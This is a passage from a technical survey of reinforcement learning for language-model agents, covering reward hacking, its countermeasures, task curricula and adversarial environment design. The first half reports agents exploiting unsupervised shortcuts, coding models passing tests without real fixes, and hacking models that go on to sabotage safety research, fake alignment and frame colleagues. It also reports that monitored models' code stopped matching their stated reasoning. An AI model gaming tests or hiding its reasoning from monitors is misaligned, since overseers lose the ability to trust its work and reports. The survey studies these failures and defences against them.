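Çağatan and Zhao explain the result as a failure to explore. A language model can read the grid from the start, they argue, so it goes straight for the nearest reward and never comes across the safe route. They tried several remedies:

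- GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same state, led to the same behaviour as GRPO on Absent Supervisor.
- A prompt that encouraged the agent to look around made it explore more at first. Once it found the shortcut, it settled on it as before.
- Showing the agent its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output (a weight of 0.01) had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger reduced the model's output to nonsense.

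These results are solid, but they don't show that competence is the cause. The untrained Qwen2.5 models were barely competent. On Absent Supervisor, the smallest one scored exactly −50 with every seed, the score for using all 50 moves without reaching the goal. Leike and colleagues trained two older algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the same puzzles in 2017, and those agents also took the shortcut when unsupervised and moved back and forth in the boat race. They were small networks that started with no knowledge of language.

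The 14-billion-parameter model's result on Absent Supervisor is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent never finds the safe route. An agent that always crosses the penalty square gets less than 50 points without a supervisor and less than 20 with one, so it averages less than 35. This model averaged about 40. It must have taken the safe route in many of the supervised episodes, and its gap of 15 points implies that it crossed the penalty square in nearly all the unsupervised ones.

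A simpler explanation is that the agents learned what the reward favoured. Crossing the square when unsupervised is the best policy for the observed reward, and in Boat Race shuttling back and forth earns exactly as much reward as racing. Neither perfect exploration nor finer credit assignment would change this. Poor exploration does fit the results in Island Navigation, where the observed reward and the hidden score are the same. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, because drowning ended the episode before the penalties for moving added up. Reaching the goal earned much more reward, and one run with a 14-billion-parameter model found it.

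### Prompts that leave out the goal

The prompts deliberately withhold the goal so that a model can't simply recite the safe answer. This makes it hard to call the behavior cheating, because the model hasn't been told that its boat is in a race. To test whether the missing goal explained the results, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, and its observed reward from −19.94 to 6.82. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached 48.42 without being told, so they conclude that the prompt isn't the main problem.

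The experiment supports the objection more than Çağatan and Zhao acknowledge. One added instruction closed 54% of the distance between the two models. They call the original −9.06 a clear exploit, but an observed reward of −19.94 is plain failure, since shuttling would earn about 25. The distance that remained after the instruction may reflect a lack of navigation skill. Çağatan and Zhao changed the goal only for an untrained model, on one puzzle. A more informative test would be to state the goal in the prompt *during training* and see whether the agent still learns to shuttle.

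### Reward hacking in production training

Coding tasks don't have this ambiguity, because it is usually clear to the model that it should fix the program, not fool the tests. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on models that learned to hack while training in the company's own production coding environments. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the Anthropic researchers first told the models about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents added to their earlier training, and then applied reinforcement learning. Models that discovered the hacks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that this included sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned.

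If this holds generally, a loophole in one coding task can damage a model's conduct everywhere. Two teams have tried to reproduce it with open models and got different results. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four models on programming contests with three built-in loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes, every model learned to use them under most settings, even though the prompt also asked the models not to. When the loopholes were described only in synthetic training documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models did not. In the four document-trained runs where the model learned to hack, average misalignment across the tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one scenario, in which the model can frame a colleague for a compliance violation. The model did this 65% of the time in one run, while no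 run exceeded 15% on the other tests listed.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution fails. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to.

They also tested *inoculation prompting*, the countermeasure that had worked most reliably at Anthropic. During training, the prompt states that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacks, but no longer seems to learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never hacked. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents with the same message made it more misaligned after it learned to hack (0.37 to 0.55 on a combined score, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents), even though it endorsed the message when asked.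 Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in their own models, so the method may depend on the model or the wording. Anthropic has nevertheless used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

### How often coding environments reward wrong solutions

How often agents hack the reward depends on both the environment and the model. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how hackable environments are by asking a model to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. The models saw part of the correct solution, so they knew what to avoid. Without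 it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. Both models were asked to cheat, and an agent in training may never look for the same weaknesses.

Rajan also examined episodes used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers had kept these episodes because the tests passed, but 6.9% of the 873 examined contained a wrong fix. The estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviewed the episodes. One patch recognised the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers. No person checked the labels, but the reviewing models could only reject differences that had already appeared when the code ran, so a large overcount is unlikely.

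Many leaks take no ingenuity to exploit. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training with a large collection of environments, found 60 environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from the MiMo collection, the finished implementation was still in the project's version history. In another collection, agents earned 11 of the 19 full rewards by fetching material over the network.

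*Countdown-Code* (2026) cites cheating rates of up to 76% for frontier models on ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark whose tests contradict the task, so models can pass only by cheating. Because this creates unusual pressure to cheat, the figure doesn't show how often models cheat in ordinary work.

### Penalties, filters and repairs

The remedies tried in the gridworlds left the faulty reward in place, but work on coding agents has tested remedies that change what earns the reward or which episodes count. The broadest comparison is *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, by Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026). They seeded a 4-billion-parameter model with 11,000 examples, 3,000 of which showed hacking, and trained it with GRPO on 256 code repositories with known weaknesses. They then tested it on 120 new tasks whose weaknesses could still be exploited.

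| Countermeasure | Hacking during training | Hacking on new tasks | New tasks truly solved at least once in 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 30.5% | 79.4% | 22.5% |
| Zero reward if a monitor flags the reasoning or code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Zero reward if a monitor flags the code alone | 0.25% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Zero reward if checks on the running code flag it | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
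| Dropping every flagged task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Ignoring flagged episodes | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repairing the environment | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

In the last row, the agent keeps its reward for the hack, so it has no immediate incentive to hide the hack. A second model then patches the environment. The patch takes effect only if the task is unchanged, the hack fails and a correct solution still passes. These checks also catch false alarms, where a correct solution is flagged as a hack, because no patch can block that solution and let an equivalent one through. None of the 448 false alarms in the audited runs changed the environment.

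Dropping flagged tasks failed because it removed 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55. The monitor that read the reasoning also failed, because the share of passing episodes whose code matched the stated reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. A monitor that read only the code worked much better, but it flagged 5.6% of valid solutions, which may explain the lower solve rate.

Four of the methods nearly eliminated hacking, so the argument for repair depends on the last column, where repair beats ignoring flagged episodes by 6.7 points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each method had only one run and the p-value is 0.043. The experiment also gave the model a single turn per task, so it provides little evidence about agents that work in a sandbox for hours.

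Penalties look less dependable in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which ran every condition with ten random seeds and didn't give the model any hacks to start from. Most runs still ended in hacking when the penalty came from a language-model judge or from a probe that reads the model's activations. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the policy can't learn a pattern from random mistakes. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

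Wong and colleagues also found that adding easier problems reduced hacking. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. This may be because GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages, and when the agent can't yet solve a task legitimately, a rare success is likely to be a hack.

Developers of large models combine several of these measures. *MiMo-V2.6*'s developers removed leftover solutions from the environments, cut off network access and had a separate agent search for exploits, repeating the process until the agent found none. A grader also set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of episodes throughout training, but 2% of a batch of 25,000 would be 500 episodes, and the count excludes hacks that the grader missed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar precautions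 and grades each patch in a separate environment that the agent can't alter. Teaching a model good values first does not replace these precautions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), character training did not prevent gpt-oss-20b from learning to hack.

It also matters when repairs begin. Lu and colleagues started repairing environments after a model had already learned to hack. Hacking on its training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two updates, but the model still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts at new tasks with unrepaired weaknesses.

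## Choosing tasks by the agent's success rate

Even with a sound reward, an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves, because every episode in the group gets the same score. A *curriculum* is a rule for choosing which tasks the agent trains on next. Many curricula for language-model agents target tasks that the agent solves about half the time.

### Why middling tasks give the largest updates

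Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $p$, for a reward of 1 or 0. In a group of $G$ episodes, $\bar R$ is the share that succeed. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the variance of the rewards in the group is $\bar R-\bar R^2$. Over many groups, $\bar R$ has a mean of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)/G$, which makes the average of $\bar R^2$ equal to $p^2+p(1-p)/G$. The expected variance within a group is therefore

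$$\mathbb E\big[\bar R-\bar R^2\big]=p-p^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p).$$

A task's *learnability* is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the task. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, falls to 0.09 at success rates of 10% and 90%, and is zero at 0% and 100%.

Learnability matters because it governs the size of the update. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *GenEnv* that the expected squared length of a policy-gradient update with baseline $p$ lies between two fixed multiples of $p(1-p)$. The proof assumes that successes and failures would move the weights by broadly similar amounts if they had the same advantage.

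A large update may not be useful. If the task were to call a coin toss, the agent would succeed half the time, which maximizes learnability, but it would have nothing to learn. The squared length in the proof includes both this noise and any real progress. *RAGEN-2* reports the same problem on very slippery ice, where its variance filter stopped helping.

### What changes when GRPO divides by the standard deviation

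The derivation applies directly to Dr. GRPO, whose squared advantages add up to $G$ times the variance. GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so in any group with at least one success and one failure

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i^2=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{\sigma_R^2}=\frac{G\,\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2}=G.$$

By this measure, a group with one success in eight has the same weight as an evenly split one. (Summing absolute values instead of squares would give it 66% as much weight.) Difficulty then affects a task's expected weight only by changing the probability that the group contains both successes and failures, $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. The table shows the expected sum of squared advantages, relative to a task with a 50% success rate.

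| Success rate | Without the division | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 64% | 84% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With groups of 64, GRPO treats a task that the agent solves 5% of the time almost the same as one that it solves half the time. Dynamic sampling removes the remaining difference because it replaces every group whose rewards are all equal. Difficulty then affects only how many groups the trainer has to sample. With groups of eight, it samples about one group to get one with unequal rewards at a success rate of 50%, three at 5% and 13 at 1%.

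With GRPO, a curriculum of tasks with middling success rates mainly saves compute. A trainer who wants those tasks to count for more in the update has to add a weight, for example by multiplying each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, which undoes GRPO's division by that number.

### Sorting and filtering existing tasks

The simplest curriculum is a fixed order. The trainer runs a model on every task beforehand, labels the tasks by success rate and starts with the easy ones. The labels go out of date as the agent improves, so other trainers measure success and filter tasks during training, as *RAGEN* does.

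A handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of success. A task with a true success rate of 50% yields exactly four successes in eight attempts only 27% of the time. Guo and colleagues prove that, given enough attempts, the task closer to the target difficulty almost always gets the better estimate. If the two tasks' true rates lie at distances $\Delta_1<\Delta_2$ from the target and each gets at least $n$ attempts, the chance of ranking them wrongly is at most

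$$4\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac29(\Delta_2-\Delta_1)^2\,n\Big).$$

For a target of 50% and tasks with true success rates of 50% and 10%, this bound stays above 1 until $n$ reaches 39. It is therefore uninformative for the group sizes that agent trainers normally use, although actual errors are much rarer than the bound implies.

### Lengthening the episode

A trainer can also change the difficulty without changing the tasks, by limiting the number of turns the agent can take. *AgentGym-RL* does this with a method called ScalingInter-RL, which starts with a low limit $h$ and raises it at regular intervals, $h_{t+1}=h_t+\delta_h$. Under a low limit, the agent can complete only tasks with short solutions, so the early updates come from those tasks.

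The turn limit was increased during training to address instability. On search tasks, an agent limited to ten turns learned quickly at first and then collapsed, while one limited to five learned stably but stopped improving. The next table compares a fixed limit with a growing one for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Environment | Fixed limit | Growing limit | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
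| WebArena (copies of real kinds of website) | 22.0% | 26.0% | 2 of 50 |
| Search questions | 34.0% | 38.3% | 17 of 400 |
| TextCraft | 89.0% | 91.0% | 2 of 100 |
| BabyAI | 92.2% | 96.7% | 4 of 90 |
| SciWorld (simulated science experiments) | 50.5% | 57.0% | 13 of 200 |

All five differences favour the growing limit, but three of them rest on four tasks or fewer. The WebArena baseline is also uncertain, since the paper's text gives it as 16% in one place.

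*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate comparison on BFCL and AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. Every agent trained for 200 updates with the same batch size. The comparison also includes a turn limit that adapts to the agent. A controller takes the 90th percentile of the lengths of recent successful episodes, adds ten turns to get a target, and moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards it. If the percentile is 14, the target is 24, so a limit of 15 rises to 15.9 and a limit of 50 falls to 47.4. The figures below are average success rates.

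| Limit on turns | AppWorld, 7 billion | AppWorld, 14 billion | BFCL, 7 billion | BFCL, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Raised in stages from 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Raised steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Adaptive | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

The steady schedule, from *AgentGym-RL*, scored 1.4 to 5.0 points higher than the better of the two fixed limits in every column. The staged schedule scored lower than a fixed limit in two of the four columns, once by 11 points, so raising the limit over time doesn't always help.

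The table lacks the most important baseline, a well-chosen fixed limit. In a separate sweep on AppWorld, Zhang, Meng and colleagues found that the smaller model performed roughly the same with all fixed limits from 30 to 60. With a limit of 30, its best-of-eight score was about 60%, compared with 56.9% for the adaptive agent. This sweep is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where a fixed limit of 50 scored only 49.2% on the same measure. An adaptive limit removes the need to search for a good fixed value, and it reduced tokens per update by up to 25% on AppWorld, but it may not produce a better agent than a good fixed limit would.

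### Writing new tasks from failures

Filtering can run out of suitable tasks, especially on websites, where each task needs a written instruction and a way to check the result. WebRL, a training method for web agents, makes new tasks from the ones the agent fails. According to *AutoGLM* (2024), a model rewrites each failed instruction into simpler or more complicated versions, a critic filters these versions, and in the next phase the agent trains on those that remain. The changing tasks make the policy drift from what it learned earlier, which *AutoGLM* identifies as a major difficulty of curriculum training.

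Nobody has written a checker for these invented tasks. According to *WebSynthesis* (2025), WebRL uses a learned model to judge outcomes, so the agent may learn to produce results that the model accepts instead of completing the task.

*From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) avoids this by letting the model change only the settings of a program that generates puzzles. In these puzzles, several agents must cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. After each round of training, the model reads summaries of its behaviour and failures and chooses the map sizes, the density of holes and how often the agents' paths conflict. The puzzle rules stay the same, so the same checks still work.

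Redesigning the environment during training produced better overall results for a 4-billion-parameter model than keeping the environment fixed. The trained model was also better at designing environments than the original model. According to *From Trainee to Trainer*, the successful redesigns used evidence of failure and kept settings that already worked.

### Rewarding a task writer for uncertainty

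A second model can also learn to write tasks. In R-Zero, a challenger writes questions and a solver answers them, and the two train in alternation. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the challenger's reward as

$$r=1-2\left|\,q-\tfrac12\,\right|,$$

where $q$ is the share of the solver's attempts that give its most common answer. The reward is 1 when $q$ is 50%, and falls in a straight line to zero as $q$ approaches 100%. Learnability has the same peak but falls more gently near it. At 25%, for example, the straight-line formula gives half of its maximum and $p(1-p)$ gives three-quarters.

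The bigger difference is that $q$ measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose the solver attempts a question ten times and answers "12" five times, "15" three times and "9" twice. The challenger gets the full reward even if the right answer is 15. A question to which the solver always gives the same wrong answer earns nothing, although the solver could learn from it. An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward if the solver's answers split evenly between two readings. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* also objects that uncertainty is often an unreliable guide to whether a question will teach the solver to use tools.

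In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model both proposes coding tasks intended to be learnable and learns to solve them, without any tasks or solutions written by people.

### GenEnv: a simulator that aims for 50%

GenEnv applies the idea to tasks for agents. It trains two language models of 7 billion parameters, one as the agent and the other as an environment simulator that writes tasks. Each round of training has four steps:

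1. The simulator writes a batch of task variations, each with its context, its tools and a way to check the answer.
2. The agent attempts them. For a structured action, such as a call to a tool, it earns 1 only for an exact match with the target. For a free-form answer, it earns a similarity score between 0 and 1.
3. The simulator earns $\exp(-\beta(\hat p-0.5)^2)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the batch that the agent solved and $\beta$ sets how sharply the reward falls away from 50%.
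4. GRPO updates the agent. The simulator trains by imitating its own past tasks, with weights that increase with their reward.

The simulator learns only from batches in which the agent solved between 40% and 60% of the tasks. The rewards within that band are nearly equal unless $\beta$ is large. With $\beta$ at 10, for example, a batch at the edge of the band would get a weight only 9% lower than one in the centre. So the filter probably has most of the effect on the simulator's training, and the exact shape of the reward matters little.

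| Benchmark | Before training | After GenEnv |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, scored one step at a time | 14.2% | 54.5% |
| BFCL, scored one turn at a time | 7.0% | 41.8% |
| API-Bank (calls to software tools) | 61.6% | 79.1% |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| TravelPlanner | 14.3% | 16.6% |
| Average | 33.0% | 53.6% |

Guo and colleagues split the ALFWorld chores into single steps for the test, so the score cannot be compared with the success rates of about 90% that other methods report. The average gain of 20.6 points also does not measure the value of the curriculum, because the starting model had no training on GenEnv's tasks.

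A better test compares GenEnv with a version whose simulator wrote new tasks in every round but received no training. GenEnv scored 12.3% higher, which is evidence that targeting difficulty helps. GenEnv also scored 0.458 on validation tasks, compared with 0.438 for training on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, even though the fixed set contained about 3.3 times as much synthetic data.

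The evidence that the simulator calibrated the difficulty is weaker. The agent's success rate on simulated tasks rose from 14% to around 50%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the simulator's updates. But at 14%, most batches would have fallen outside the band and been left out of those updates, so the early rise may only show that the agent was improving. Guo and colleagues also cite the growth in the agent's average response from 137 to 204 tokens as evidence that the tasks got harder, but GRPO can lengthen responses by itself.

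### GRADUS: composing an environment's rules

Another approach, GRADUS (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the rules of a given environment to make tasks harder. A language model reads the environment's policies and code, then lists the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. GRADUS combines these rules into longer tasks.

In an airline example, a customer whose plans have changed wants to cancel an uninsured economy booking made more than a day ago. The policy forbids this, so in the simplest version of the task the agent must refuse. The policy lets anyone cancel a business-class booking, so in the next version the agent must find out that upgrading the booking makes the cancellation possible. Later versions add a baggage change on another booking, a replacement flight with no seats left, and a request to cancel every booking except one. Finally, GRADUS rewrites the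 request less directly, for instance by having the customer accept the upgrade only below a certain price. An untrained model's success rate fell from 87% on the shallowest tasks to 17% on the deepest.

Deep tasks are also the most likely to contain mistakes, such as a reference solution that breaks the policy, so a generator that discards every task with a failed solution will lose many of its hardest ones. GRADUS replays the reference solution and the agent's attempt in the environment. If they disagree, it repairs whichever seems wrong. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of the tasks accepted in the first round, 75% of those recovered in the second, and 83% of those recovered in the third.

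The shallow tasks are used mainly for supervised training, in which the model imitates correct solutions, and the deep ones mainly for reinforcement learning with groups of 16. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the tasks and solutions, a 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59% to 89% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

| Stage | τ²-Bench | CAR-Bench (an in-car assistant) |
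|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59% | 47% |
| After imitation | 84% | 76% |
| After reinforcement learning | 89% | 83% |

Imitation therefore accounts for about 25 of the 30 points gained on τ²-Bench. The controlled comparisons also involve only imitation. With the same writer, 8-billion-parameter student and amount of data, GRADUS averaged 76% across the two benchmarks, compared with 59% for the best alternative way of generating tasks. Much of that lead may come from coverage and correct solutions rather than depth. When Ping and colleagues removed the step that builds deeper tasks, success on ambiguous requests to the in-car assistant fell from 60% to 55%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. Removing the indirect wording lowered it to 46%. They didn't test whether sending the deep tasks to reinforcement learning works better than a random split.

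### Does the order matter?

Xi and colleagues tested how the order of tasks affects training. They divided the tasks in five environments into easy and hard ones, based on eight attempts by an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. They then trained models of two sizes on only the easy tasks, only the hard tasks, a mixture, easy then hard tasks, or hard then easy tasks. The table gives average scores on all test tasks, with the best in each row in bold.

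| Environment and model size | Easy only | Hard only | Mixture | Easy, then hard | Hard, then easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 3 billion | 81.6 | 85.2 | 87.9 | **88.7** | 85.7 |
| SearchQA, 3 billion | 36.6 | 35.3 | **41.8** | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| TextCraft, 3 billion | **76.9** | 72.3 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 73.0 |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion | 85.1 | 93.8 | 91.8 | **94.4** | 93.6 |
| BabyAI, 3 billion | 87.3 | 86.0 | 86.6 | **89.3** | 88.6 |
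| WebShop, 7 billion | 82.0 | 84.2 | **86.5** | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| SearchQA, 7 billion | 40.5 | **46.9** | 46.1 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
| TextCraft, 7 billion | 76.4 | 81.3 | 80.9 | **83.8** | 81.4 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 91.2 | **95.4** | 92.0 | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| BabyAI, 7 billion | 87.2 | 86.5 | 88.8 | **90.2** | 86.5 |

Easy-then-hard training comes first in only five of the ten rows, although Xi and colleagues write that it gives the best results in most cases. It beats the reverse order in nine rows, by 1.9 points on average, so a trainer who works in two stages should probably start with the easy tasks. Its advantage over mixing the tasks is much less clear. It wins in seven rows, with an average lead of 0.6 points, and its three losses, two on SearchQA and one on WebShop, are all larger than that.

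The mixture results also contain errors. For the larger model on ALFWorld, the paper reports 97.7 on easy tasks and 97.2 on hard ones, but 92.0 on all of them, when the overall score should fall between the other two. The same model's TextCraft and BabyAI scores are also inconsistent. Recalculating all three overall scores from the easy and hard scores turns the ALFWorld win into a loss, but still leaves an average lead of only 0.7 points. Xi and colleagues also don't report how many updates each model received, so the two-stage runs may have had more training than the others.

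Order may matter so little because skills carry over between difficulty levels. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Learnability measured before training can also be a poor guide to which tasks to train on. The larger model initially scored 47% on easy TextCraft tasks and 16% on hard ones, so the easy tasks had nearly twice the learnability. Yet training on the hard tasks alone gave the better overall result, 81.3 against 76.4. Learnability changes as the agent improves. An agent that improves quickly soon succeeds at most of the easy tasks, while its success rate on the hard ones rises into the middle range.

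## Adversaries that design the environment

A curriculum can be based on success rates, by choosing tasks that the agent solves some of the time, or it can come from a game between two players. In the game, a *teacher* chooses the settings of the environment, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a *student* learns to act in the resulting environment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this approach *unsupervised environment design*. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, and each complete choice of parameters is a *level*. Most students in this research are small neural networks that move around a grid or control a simulated robot, not language models.

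### Why failure is the wrong target

The simplest teacher chooses levels at random, but randomly placed walls rarely form a maze. A teacher rewarded for the student's failures can instead make levels that are too hard. Suppose this teacher can choose among three mazes, and the student scores 1 for reaching the goal.

| Maze | Best possible score | Student's average score | Reward for failure | Regret |
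|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Student has mastered it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable but not mastered | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The teacher earns most from the impossible maze, where the student can't learn anything. *Regret* avoids this by comparing the student's return with the best return achievable in the same level:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi).$$

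Here $\theta$ is the level, $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on that level, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for it. A teacher rewarded for regret chooses the third maze.

Dennis and colleagues saw the same difference with a simulated hopping robot whose joints a teacher could push. Once they lifted the limits on the teacher's strength, a teacher rewarded for the student's failure pushed so hard that the student's reward fell to zero and stayed there, while a teacher rewarded for regret kept the task feasible.

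### The minimax-regret guarantee

Regret also comes with a guarantee. The teacher tries to raise regret and the student tries to lower it. If they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone, the student's worst-case regret is as low as any policy can make it:

$$\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi'}\max_{\theta}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi').$$

To see why, let $v$ be the student's average regret at equilibrium. This student's regret is at most $v$ on every level, since the teacher would otherwise switch to a level with higher regret. Every other policy has an average regret of at least $v$ on the teacher's mix of levels, since the student would otherwise switch to a better one. A policy's worst regret is at least as large as its average, so no policy can have a worst-case regret below $v$.

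A policy can have low regret and still fail, so Dennis and colleagues prove a second result for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose successes score between 0.9 and 1, depending on speed, and failures score 0. A policy that succeeds in every solvable maze has a regret of at most 0.1, while one that fails in a solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.9 there. So if any policy succeeds in every solvable maze, minimising the worst regret will select one that does. In general, the result requires that scores vary less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between the two groups.

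The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. Training has to reach equilibrium, which Dennis and colleagues acknowledge it may not do, and the teacher must have access to the true regret. A single policy must be able to succeed in every solvable level, even when the student sees only part of the level. The guarantee covers only levels that the parameters can produce, so if a student trains only on different arrangements of walls, the guarantee doesn't extend to a maze with locked doors.

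### PAIRED: a second student as the yardstick

Nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated level, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second student. Their method, PAIRED, trains the *protagonist*, the student they care about, alongside a rival called the *antagonist*. Both play several episodes in each level, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The teacher and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

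The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze because both students fail. If faster solutions score higher, the teacher gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the teacher has to build harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on human-designed mazes that the students had not seen in training. PAIRED's protagonist solved the "Labyrinth" in 40% of trials and the "Maze" in 18%. Students trained by a teacher rewarded for their failure solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and students trained on random levels never solved either. Each figure comes from only 50 trials across five training runs.

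The regret estimate depends on how good the antagonist is. If both students fail in a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the teacher gets no reward for building it. The equilibrium proof therefore assumes that the teacher and the antagonist together play the best possible response to the protagonist. Without that coordination, Dennis and colleagues can guarantee only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

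### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's teacher is also hard to train, since it places dozens of objects before it receives a single reward. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) uses no trained teacher. It scores each level after the student plays it and replays high-scoring levels more often. The score is the average absolute value of the student's advantages, which are computed using PPO's value model. A large positive or negative advantage means that the value model predicted the return badly, so the student may still have something to learn from that level.

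The method also returns to levels that the student hasn't played recently, because old scores go out of date. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that the method earned 35% higher test returns than uniform sampling on the hard setting of Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. A later version, robust level replay, updates the student only on replayed levels and uses new random levels just for scoring. This preserves the minimax-regret guarantee if the scores equal the true regret.

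Random generation rarely produces a complicated level. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which builds such levels gradually, starting with empty rooms. After the student trains on a replayed level, ACCEL edits the level by adding or removing a few blocks or moving the goal. The student then plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL keeps the level if its estimated regret is high. The method relies on small edits causing only small changes in regret.

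Students trained with ACCEL solved nearly 100% of unseen test mazes, compared with less than 80% for those trained with robust level replay. These figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results and omit the worst quarter, so they provide little evidence about the worst case that the theory is meant to protect against.

### MAESTRO: choosing the level and the opponent together

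In a competitive game, the difficulty of a level depends on the opponent. A defensive opponent is hard to beat in winding corridors, and an aggressive one in an empty room. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrate the problem with a table of the student's regret:

| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
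| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Level 3 has the highest average regret of any level, and opponent C has the highest of any opponent. A teacher that chooses the level and the opponent separately therefore pairs level 3 with C, which has a regret of 0.4, even though level 1 with opponent A has a regret of 0.6.

In MAESTRO, the student plays against earlier copies of itself with frozen weights, and each copy has its own store of high-regret levels. If an opponent's weights changed, the regret estimates for its levels would go out of date. The teacher favours the opponent whose store contains the highest-regret level but gives every other opponent a minimum share of the games.

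MAESTRO's students were tested in laser-tag arenas and on Formula 1 racing tracks. They trained only on randomly generated environments, yet they could outperform specialists trained directly on the test environment.

### How well the estimates track regret

Level replay and its successors mostly rely on two estimates of regret. With $\hat A_t$ as PPO's advantage at step $t$, $V$ as the value model's prediction and $R_{\max}$ as the best return so far in the level, they are

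$$\text{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_t\max(\hat A_t,0),\qquad \text{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_t\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big).$$

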